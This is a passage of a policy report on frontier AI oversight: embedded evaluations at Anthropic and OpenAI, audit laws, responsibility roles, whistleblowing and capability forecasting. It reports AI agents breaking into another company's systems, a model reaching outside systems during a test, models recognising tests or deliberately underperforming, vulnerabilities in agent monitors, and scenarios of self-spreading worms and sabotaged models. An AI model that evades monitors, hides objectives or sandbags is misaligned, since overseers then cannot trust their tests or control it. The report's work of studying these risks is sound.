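Finally, METR needs good relations with the companies it assesses. It says this influenced the silent exit option and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although customers and regulators would find them useful.

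METR stands by its conclusions. All three weaknesses would tend to make the companies look better, so they cast more doubt on its reassuring conclusions than on its worrying ones.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its public list of assessments did not include a second report as of 23 October.

### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. They usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts.

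In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also says it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors.

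The second assessment took place at OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, sent three researchers to investigate how the agents had behaved. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later agreed to more visits, for six days in total. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

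The Anthropic pilot is the better evidence that embedded access works, because a remote tester would probably have missed what the evaluator found. But the pilot had only one evaluator, who examined part of one company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues know of no one who has tried a broader assessment of the security controls that limit what internal agents can do.

Embedded access can be more secure than remote access, because a remote tester needs login details that an attacker could steal, while an evaluator on site can use a company laptop in a supervised room. Developers may still worry about lawsuits and what evaluators overhear. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and someone suing an AI company might obtain an evaluator's findings in the same way. Confidentiality agreements and limited redactions can reduce these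 risks. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the remaining risk, because an assessment that could never expose wrongdoing would provide no assurance.

They divide the design of an assessment into seven choices:

| Choice | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can reach; whether models pursue the goals their developers intended | All three, as a minimum |
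| How to gather information | Internal systems; staff; documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long to stay | A fixed period; until the work is complete; continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | At the developer's discretion; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes; scheduled reviews where a continuous presence isn't yet feasible |
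| What terms to agree | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | All four, in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions |
| Where to take serious concerns | Nowhere in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or another oversight body; a government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government if other routes fail |

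Keeping evaluators at a developer continuously is the most demanding of these recommendations. The argument for it is that developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a three-week review soon goes out of date. American regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. But few organisations can do this work for AI, and evaluators who spend years beside the same engineers may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the findings.

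They also discuss letting a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, which might persuade more companies to take part. But this would repeat the main weakness of METR's pilot, since a company with something to hide has the strongest reason to withdraw. In the end, they recommend that developers should not be able to block publication.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

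In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models, starting with six METR staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

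METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator and reports early discussions with several other organisations.

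OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September. One principle, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports, is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
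- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training runs, and will publish some of what it learns.

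These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access it has is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on requests for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders know least about those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

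Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

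Approved employees may also be cautious. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. If he is right, even formally permitted interviews with staff will reveal less than they should.

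The best feature of OpenAI's programme is that assessors can describe its limits, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Readers of METR's spring report did not always have that information.

### Audits and the White House accord

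All these arrangements are voluntary, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that volunteers risks embarrassment and lawsuits it could avoid by refusing. A legal duty removes that advantage of refusing. The European Code already requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

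The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, so it is narrower than an embedded assessment. In the hospital test, an auditor could ask whether the company ran the test it had promised and whether its framework let it count crashed attempts as failures. The auditor would have no mandate to object that a threshold of 20 successes was too dangerous. An embedded evaluator could raise that objection and look for dangers the framework never mentions, but has no legal right to work inside the company.

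Audit laws also raise the question of who is fit to be an auditor. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a state register and giving people a way to report misconduct. A register would make it harder for an auditor with a poor record to go unnoticed, but it would do less to show that an auditor understands frontier models.

At the federal level, outside checking rests only on a voluntary promise. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI undertook to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each company can decide how much access to give and whether the evaluator may publish. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026),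 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A weak shared commitment can therefore give a company an easier standard to meet than the one it had set itself.

### Can good behaviour prove that a model is safe?

Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot show this. A model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

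Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If testing would reveal such an objective half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If a model with a hidden objective would always recognise a test and behave well, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the evaluator runs.

Some evidence suggests that models are moving in this direction. Charnock and colleagues report that while OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. They also describe "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking Anthropic model with a strong tendency to join a simulated cyberattack. Anthropic's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

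Seth and Sankarapu compare the access evaluators would need to check the claims in 21 laws, bills and policies with the access evaluators routinely get. They call the difference the "audit gap". In the seven cases they examine most closely, evaluators never have enough access to check every kind of claim. California's SB 53 gets the worst rating, which means the necessary access is not available at scale.

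This overstates what the laws demand. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it manages the risks of internal use, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law with its own documents even if nobody can verify the underlying claim. Their argument works better as a warning to anyone who treats a clean test result as proof of safety. They accept that behavioural tests can show a model has a dangerous ability. The hospital test is good evidence that the model can take over a network, because it did so 14 times, but its failures are much weaker evidence of what it cannot do.

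They propose that evaluators also look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical detector that reads a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Evaluators would still have many false alarms to check. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe this accurate would catch at least 95 but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

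Embedded access should help, because it can include versions of a model saved during training. Apollo will be able to query such versions at OpenAI, so it may catch a tendency that appears midway through training but is no longer visible at the end. Seth and Sankarapu based their ratings on the voluntary access that was routine in 2024 and 2025, so the newest arrangements could narrow the gap they measured.

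METR's report offers a different reply, which is that evaluators do not have to prove that agents would not try to start a rogue deployment if the agents are not capable enough to keep one going. This seems the stronger reply for now, but experiments have shown that models can deliberately underperform in tests, and METR expects rogue deployments to become substantially more robust as capabilities improve.

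### Evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

Evaluators also have commercial reasons to go easy on developers. In the clearest case, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

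Non-profit evaluators avoid part of this problem. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI for its pilot. But METR accepts free use of the companies' models, OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and neither can do this work if a company withdraws access. METR has admitted that it left out some unflattering claims, which shows that an evaluator can feel this pressure without being paid.

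Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar conflicts of interest. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised, and audit firms have to disclose relationships that might affect their independence. AI evaluators could adopt both rules, rotate their staff and keep editorial control of their reports. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave too few qualified people.

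These rules deal with money and future jobs better than with access. An evaluator would have less to fear if the law guaranteed some auditor access to the company every year, as the Illinois law does from 2028. But Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor, so a company that dislikes one year's audit can look for a more lenient firm the next. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors and charging the developers for them.

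## Who inside a developer is answerable for the risk?

A warning about a dangerous model is useful only if it reaches someone whose job is to act on it. Responsibility norms are the shared rules, written or unwritten, that determine who must assess a risk, who may stop a project and who answers for the result. In the hospital test, the engineer knows that nine attempts crashed, and the chief executive can delay the release. Without a norm that connects them, the engineer may assume that her manager has passed the problem on. The manager may assume that the safety team would have objected if it mattered, and the chief executive may take everyone's silence as approval.

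### Four roles in the European Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, sets out these roles in detail. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities. They can choose how, but the Code presumes that a company complies if it follows the arrangement below.

| Role | Task | Who holds it in the suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|
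| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks from models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check on them and assess risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product development |
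| Assurance | Tell the board whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The head of research owns the risk because research creates it, so the company can't treat safety as another department's responsibility. But the head of research also wants the model released, so an executive without that interest monitors the risk. Assurance is a further check, since the monitoring executive may be slow to report their own team's mistakes.

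In the hospital test, the head of research would have to get the testing software fixed. The chief risk officer could refuse to accept 14 out of 40 as a reliable result. Internal audit could ask whether the company always counts crashes as failures, and the board committee would hear the answer. Signatories also have to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing time to rerun the test, the chief risk officer could do little more than express doubt about the result.

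The Code also calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of signs that a company has one. They include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use. Because these are only examples, a company doesn't have to meet all seven. Some are also hard to interpret. If a reporting channel goes unused for a year, staff may have had no concerns, or they may have been afraid to report them.

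### What experts wanted in 2023

Several of these roles were only proposals when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 experts whether leading AI companies should adopt 50 practices, and 51 replied (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). A majority supported each practice except telling other companies before releasing a powerful model, which 42% supported.

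| Practice | Agreed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 98% | EU law requires it; the American states require large developers to publish their methods and results |
| Commission outside audits of models | 98% | The Code requires outside evaluation; Illinois will require audits of compliance from 2028 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other companies | 96% | The laws require reports of serious incidents to the authorities, but few near misses qualify |
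| Pause development if a model is dangerous enough | 92% | No American state requires it |
| Have an independent internal audit team | 86% | Part of the Code's suggested arrangement |
| Have a board risk committee | 81% | Part of the Code's suggested arrangement |
| Have a chief risk officer | 79% | Part of the Code's suggested arrangement |
| Treat internal use like external release | 78% | California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use |

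Legislators have thus mostly adopted the practices that produce information. A pause would most directly stop a dangerous project, and it had more support than any of the three governance roles, but it has made less progress in American law. Whistleblower protection appears only in a list of respondents' suggested additions to the 50 practices, yet California and the EU now both have it.

The authors chose which experts to survey, and 25 of the 51 worked at AI companies, so the survey isn't evidence of what the wider public or even most AI researchers wanted. Those 25 supported the practices more than the academics did, perhaps because agreeing that companies "should" do something committed nobody to doing it.

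### OpenAI: a committee that can stop a release

At OpenAI, one group assesses the risk and another decides how to respond. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the company's thresholds would allow it.

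In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe. The document makes the board of an Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. It doesn't explain what the directors could do if they disagreed with management in California. It also doesn't name the executives who own or monitor the risk, although it refers readers to an appendix of the older framework.

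This second document covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get round the company's oversight, so much internal use falls outside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes other controls for internal use, including alignment tests and close monitoring.

If the hospital test took place at OpenAI, the engineer's doubts should reach the Safety Advisory Group. She could point out that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they did but couldn't rule it out. The nine crashed attempts leave the same doubt about this model. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions this only as an example of past caution and doesn't commit OpenAI to doing so again. Even if the group agreed with her, management could reject its advice. The committee could then overrule management if it heard about the dispute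 before the release. The framework lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect an incident but doesn't describe how an employee could appeal to the committee against a release.

A real test result went through this structure in August 2026. OpenAI's staff had spent a few days evaluating Astra, an unreleased model, and found significant advances in its ability to write software and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the evening of 6 August the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI told the public the next day. The staff who ran the tests did not have to prove that Astra was dangerous, and the engineer in the hospital test would need to be treated the same way.

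Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wants people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. It is reassuring that OpenAI appointed someone willing to write this, but his appointment doesn't show that the committee will use its power. To know that, outsiders would need to see it halt or delay a release that management wanted.

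OpenAI has meanwhile brought its safety staff closer to its researchers. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the company's safety work, left in July 2026. The safety department then moved under Mia Glaese, vice president for research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety engineers would have a say much earlier, when the company makes its basic decisions about a model. This is an advantage, because changing a model's design is easier than delaying a finished product. But the Code suggests keeping the monitoring executive out of research so that nobody has to check their own work. The merger doesn't necessarily break the Code, since OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to somebody else or may comply in another way.

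### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's main outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is one step further from release decisions. Its small group of trustees has no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they could eventually elect a majority. The trust can therefore change who runs the company, but it has no vote on whether to release a particular model. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

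Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to release. Before releasing a model, they had to send their decision and the evidence for it to the board and the trust. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the policy called for a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Anthropic has since changed most of the policy, so this account describes the system's original design and may not match how it works today.

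Under that design, the engineer's doubts would have gone into a report for the chief executive and the officer. If they had dismissed her doubts, she could have complained anonymously only if the company had broken its policy, which would have been hard to argue if the policy didn't explain how to count crashed attempts. The board and the trust would have seen the evidence before release, and the board could have stepped in. The trustees could have protested, or in time elected different directors, but by then customers would already have been using the model.

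The officer's independence raised the same difficulty as OpenAI's merger. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understood the models as well as anyone, but he was also partly responsible for making them more capable.

OpenAI's committee is better suited to stopping a single dangerous release, and Anthropic's trust to replacing directors who repeatedly approve such releases. Both depend on other people to tell them what the tests found, so neither will know about a crash that nobody mentions in the report.

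### Staff as a channel of transparency

Employees can supply that missing information, if it is safe for them to speak. SB 53 therefore requires a large frontier developer to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and breaches of the law. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. A report about the crashed attempts would reach the board even if every manager in between wanted to ignore it, though perhaps not before the release on 1 June.

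SB 53 also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The company can't use a contract to prevent such a disclosure.

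This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, for the San Francisco Public Press, that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The engineer who ran the hospital test is almost certainly covered, but a colleague in sales who hears about the crashes over lunch and a contractor who maintains the testing software probably aren't.

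The best answer to this criticism is that other laws fill much of the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 forbids large developers from breaking their own safety frameworks or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, so the general law could protect the colleague in sales who reported either.

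But the general law doesn't help much with legal dangers, and SB 53 leaves many dangers legal because it lets developers choose their own thresholds. If the company openly set its threshold at 39 successes in 40 and released a model that scored 38, it might not have broken any law. The engineer could still report the danger under SB 53, but her colleague would have little protection. So the critics are right about the cases where a special law for AI matters most.

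European law protects a wider group, since the EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, trainees and former employees as well as current staff. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a company that ignores a serious danger is also more likely to be in breach. The directive offers less protection to an engineer in San Francisco, whose employment falls under American law.

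The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code said in a statement alongside it in July 2025 that existing protection was limited. They recommended that the European Commission open a dedicated channel for reporting AI risks anonymously, with deadlines for a response and clear rules on trade secrets. The Commission opened a channel that November.

Non-disparagement agreements, in which employees promise not to criticise their employer, can silence people who no longer work for a company. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign one and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. It abandoned the practice after journalists revealed it. Anthropic later promised in its policy that any such clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns. SB 53's ban on silencing contracts guarantees less, because it protects reports to officials and superiors but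 not to journalists or the public.

### Did warnings from staff change anything?

The Astra result is the clearest recent case of a staff finding leading to action. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, was tightening restrictions on its research systems, and was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But the staff's evaluation wasn't the only reason to act, because one of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently reached outside systems during an internal test. The staff also weren't dissenting from management, since testing Astra was their job.

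Former employees have had some success by appealing to outsiders. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to let them argue against the company's plan to end its non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI gave up the plan in May, citing its talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The twelve were part of a larger campaign, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

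OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three people in October 2026 could discourage other staff from raising concerns, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

These cases can't show how often warnings work. If an engineer persuades her manager to rerun a test, nobody outside the company is likely to hear about it, whereas an employee who resigns in protest may make the news. The public record therefore probably makes companies look less responsive than they are. But it also omits employees who are ignored and stay silent.

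### How a company can follow its rules into a disaster

Clear roles and protected channels may still not be enough. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards catastrophe. "Normalisation of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Nobody has to act in bad faith. Barkett and colleagues identify four causes:

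- **Production pressure** gradually shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to slow down.
- **False assurance from past success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps information from the people who need it, simply because work is divided among departments.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** occurs as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

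Suppose that three years ago, the company counted two crashed attempts in the hospital test as failures because it had no time to repeat them. It released the model, and no hospital suffered an attack. The next team did the same with five crashes. By the time a team has nine, counting crashes as failures is standard practice at the company. The safety framework doesn't cover how to count them, so nobody has broken a rule.

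Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

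Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier shuttle flights and documented the damage openly, but it came to look acceptable because the shuttle returned safely each time. By 1986 the launch schedule had slipped several times, and the engineers had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe, whereas previously someone would have had to prove that it was safe.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen 38% of the time. The engineers also had better evidence than they managed to present. The discussion the night before the launch concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear link with temperature. When the presidential commission on the accident included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above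 and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Past success is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle. NASA flew much the same design each time, while an AI developer releases a more capable model each time, so the harmlessness of one model is little evidence of what the next could do. Barkett and colleagues also point out that developers write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks. They compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work that the American aviation regulator was nominally responsible for. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

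The paper is less convincing when it suggests that the same process is already under way in AI companies. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three disasters they examine can't show how often such drift ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation and healthcare. If the signs are present everywhere, nobody can use them to predict which organisation is about to have an accident. The claim about completing every process also fits some of the cases better than others. By the paper's own account, what operators did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant differed widely from the written procedures.

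Deviance is also harder to identify in AI, because the industry has few settled standards to deviate from. The safety frameworks come closest. Zhu found that developers mostly weakened, removed or relocated the commitments they changed. This looks like drift, but companies might also be dropping rules that turned out not to work. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether revisions follow new safety evidence, which would suggest learning, or competitive events such as a rival's release, which would suggest drift. They leave this test to future research.

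They also concede that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. A company that had stopped noticing warnings would be unlikely to pause a major training run, as OpenAI did in August. But OpenAI paused after a model had already reached systems it should not have, and people in the other industries also took precautions after accidents.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up a separate chain of command that isn't responsible for release dates. This would help the engineer, but a company could learn to answer objections as routinely as it counts crashes. They also propose that a model move to the next stage only if the company has positive evidence that it is safe, a requirement that would be harder to turn into a routine. The burden of proof would then shift from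 the engineer to the company, which would have to repeat the nine crashed attempts to show that the hospital model was below the threshold.

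## How do developers and experts look ahead together?

Before a developer can show that a model is safe enough, it has to decide which harms to look for and when to test for them. Both decisions depend on guesses about models that don't exist yet. Developers make most of these guesses alone, but the European Code lets them pool some of their estimates, and academics, forecasters and governments run their own exercises.

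### From a threat model to a test

A threat model describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, or how the system might cause harm on its own, and which defences exist against it. A risk scenario is one concrete story based on a threat model. The Code requires signatories to write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, but they can choose how many to write and how detailed to make them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, includes some examples. In one, an AI system finds several serious software flaws and uses them to build a self-spreading worm that moves through critical systems. In another, a model that runs much of a company's research plants hidden weaknesses in the models that governments and businesses use.

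Scenarios help testers decide what to measure. For example, a gang that wants to shut down a hospital for ransom has to break into the network, spread to the machines that matter, lock the data before anyone notices, and collect the money. If criminals can already do everything except spread through the network, the developer should test whether its model can help with that step. A developer that started from the available benchmarks might instead measure how well its model answers questions about malware. METR cautions that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm.

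Under the Code, developers then estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, in words, scores or numbers. Breaking the scenario into steps makes this easier. If there is a 50% chance that a capable gang attacks a hospital this year, a 40% chance that the model gets it through the network, and a 25% chance that the hospital's backups fail, the chance of a shutdown is 5%. All three inputs are rough, but the calculation shows what would help most. Backups that fail only 10% of the time would cut the risk to 2%.

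Developers also have to decide when to test. The Code calls for quick, often automated tests at "trigger points", which a developer can define by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access. METR's template suggests a test at every doubling of effective compute, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or does significant work inside the company. A worrying result should lead to a fuller assessment.

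Some safeguards have to be ready before a model exists. Under METR's template, a developer must have strong protection against the theft of model weights before it develops a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks as cheaply as human experts. Otherwise thieves could take the weights as soon as training produced them. Testing the finished model would come too late, so the developer needs to forecast what the model will be able to do.

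### How wide should a safety margin be?

A safety margin is the gap between the test result at which a developer acts and the result it considers dangerous. The Code requires the margin to allow for improvements after the test, weaknesses in the test, and safeguards that fail.

The hospital test shows why a company needs one. The test's threshold is 20 successes in 40 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would average exactly 20, but by chance it would score 19 or lower about 44% of the time, and the company would treat it as below the threshold. If the company acted at 15 successes instead, it would miss such a model only about 4% of the time. It would also get more false alarms, since a weaker model that averages 14 successes would trigger the stronger safeguards about 43% of the time.

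The margin also has to cover whatever the model gains before the next test. The company's previous model succeeded twice and its new one 14 times, so a margin of five is far too small if the company tests only once per model. If it tested at every doubling of compute, and the two models were four doublings apart, successes would rise by an average of three between tests. A margin of five would cover steady growth at that rate, but it would leave little room for bad luck in the test, and abilities don't always grow steadily.

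Safeguards take time to build too, so a developer has to forecast its own progress on them. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has included Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe the safety work the company plans to do. Such a plan is most useful alongside a forecast of capabilities. If a company expects to reach a capability threshold in 11 months but needs 15 to finish the matching safeguard, it has to speed up the safeguard or slow down the model. Either date may slip, and a roadmap that the company can revise doesn't oblige it to wait for the safeguard.

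### When could a model do a month's work?

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to extend a trend. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, would be about 14 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings.

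How long that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Basis | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate in January 2026 for the period since 2024 | 11 months |
| 4 months | Later estimates, including Anthropic's | 15 months |
| 7 months | METR's longer trend, 2019 to 2025 | 27 months |

Counted from February 2026, the forecast ranges from January 2027 to spring 2028. A developer that needed 12 months to build the safeguards for such a model, and started immediately, would finish a month late on the fastest trend and 15 months early on the slowest. It could reasonably start with the inexpensive parts that take a long time, such as design and recruitment, and delay the expensive parts until the trend is clearer.

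In its template, METR asks developers to give a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the date when they will pass their current risk tier. A developer that has its safeguards ready by the median date accepts, by its own estimate, a 50% chance of being late. Preparing for the 10th percentile reduces this to 10%, but it usually means paying for safeguards well before they are needed.

The range in the table understates the uncertainty. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. Going from 12 hours to 16 takes only 0.4 of a doubling, so the other 3.4 doublings lie beyond what METR can currently measure well. If progress slowed sharply at 30 hours, METR might not be able to tell. The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon was 6 or 24 hours rather than 12, the date would move by one doubling time, or three to seven months.

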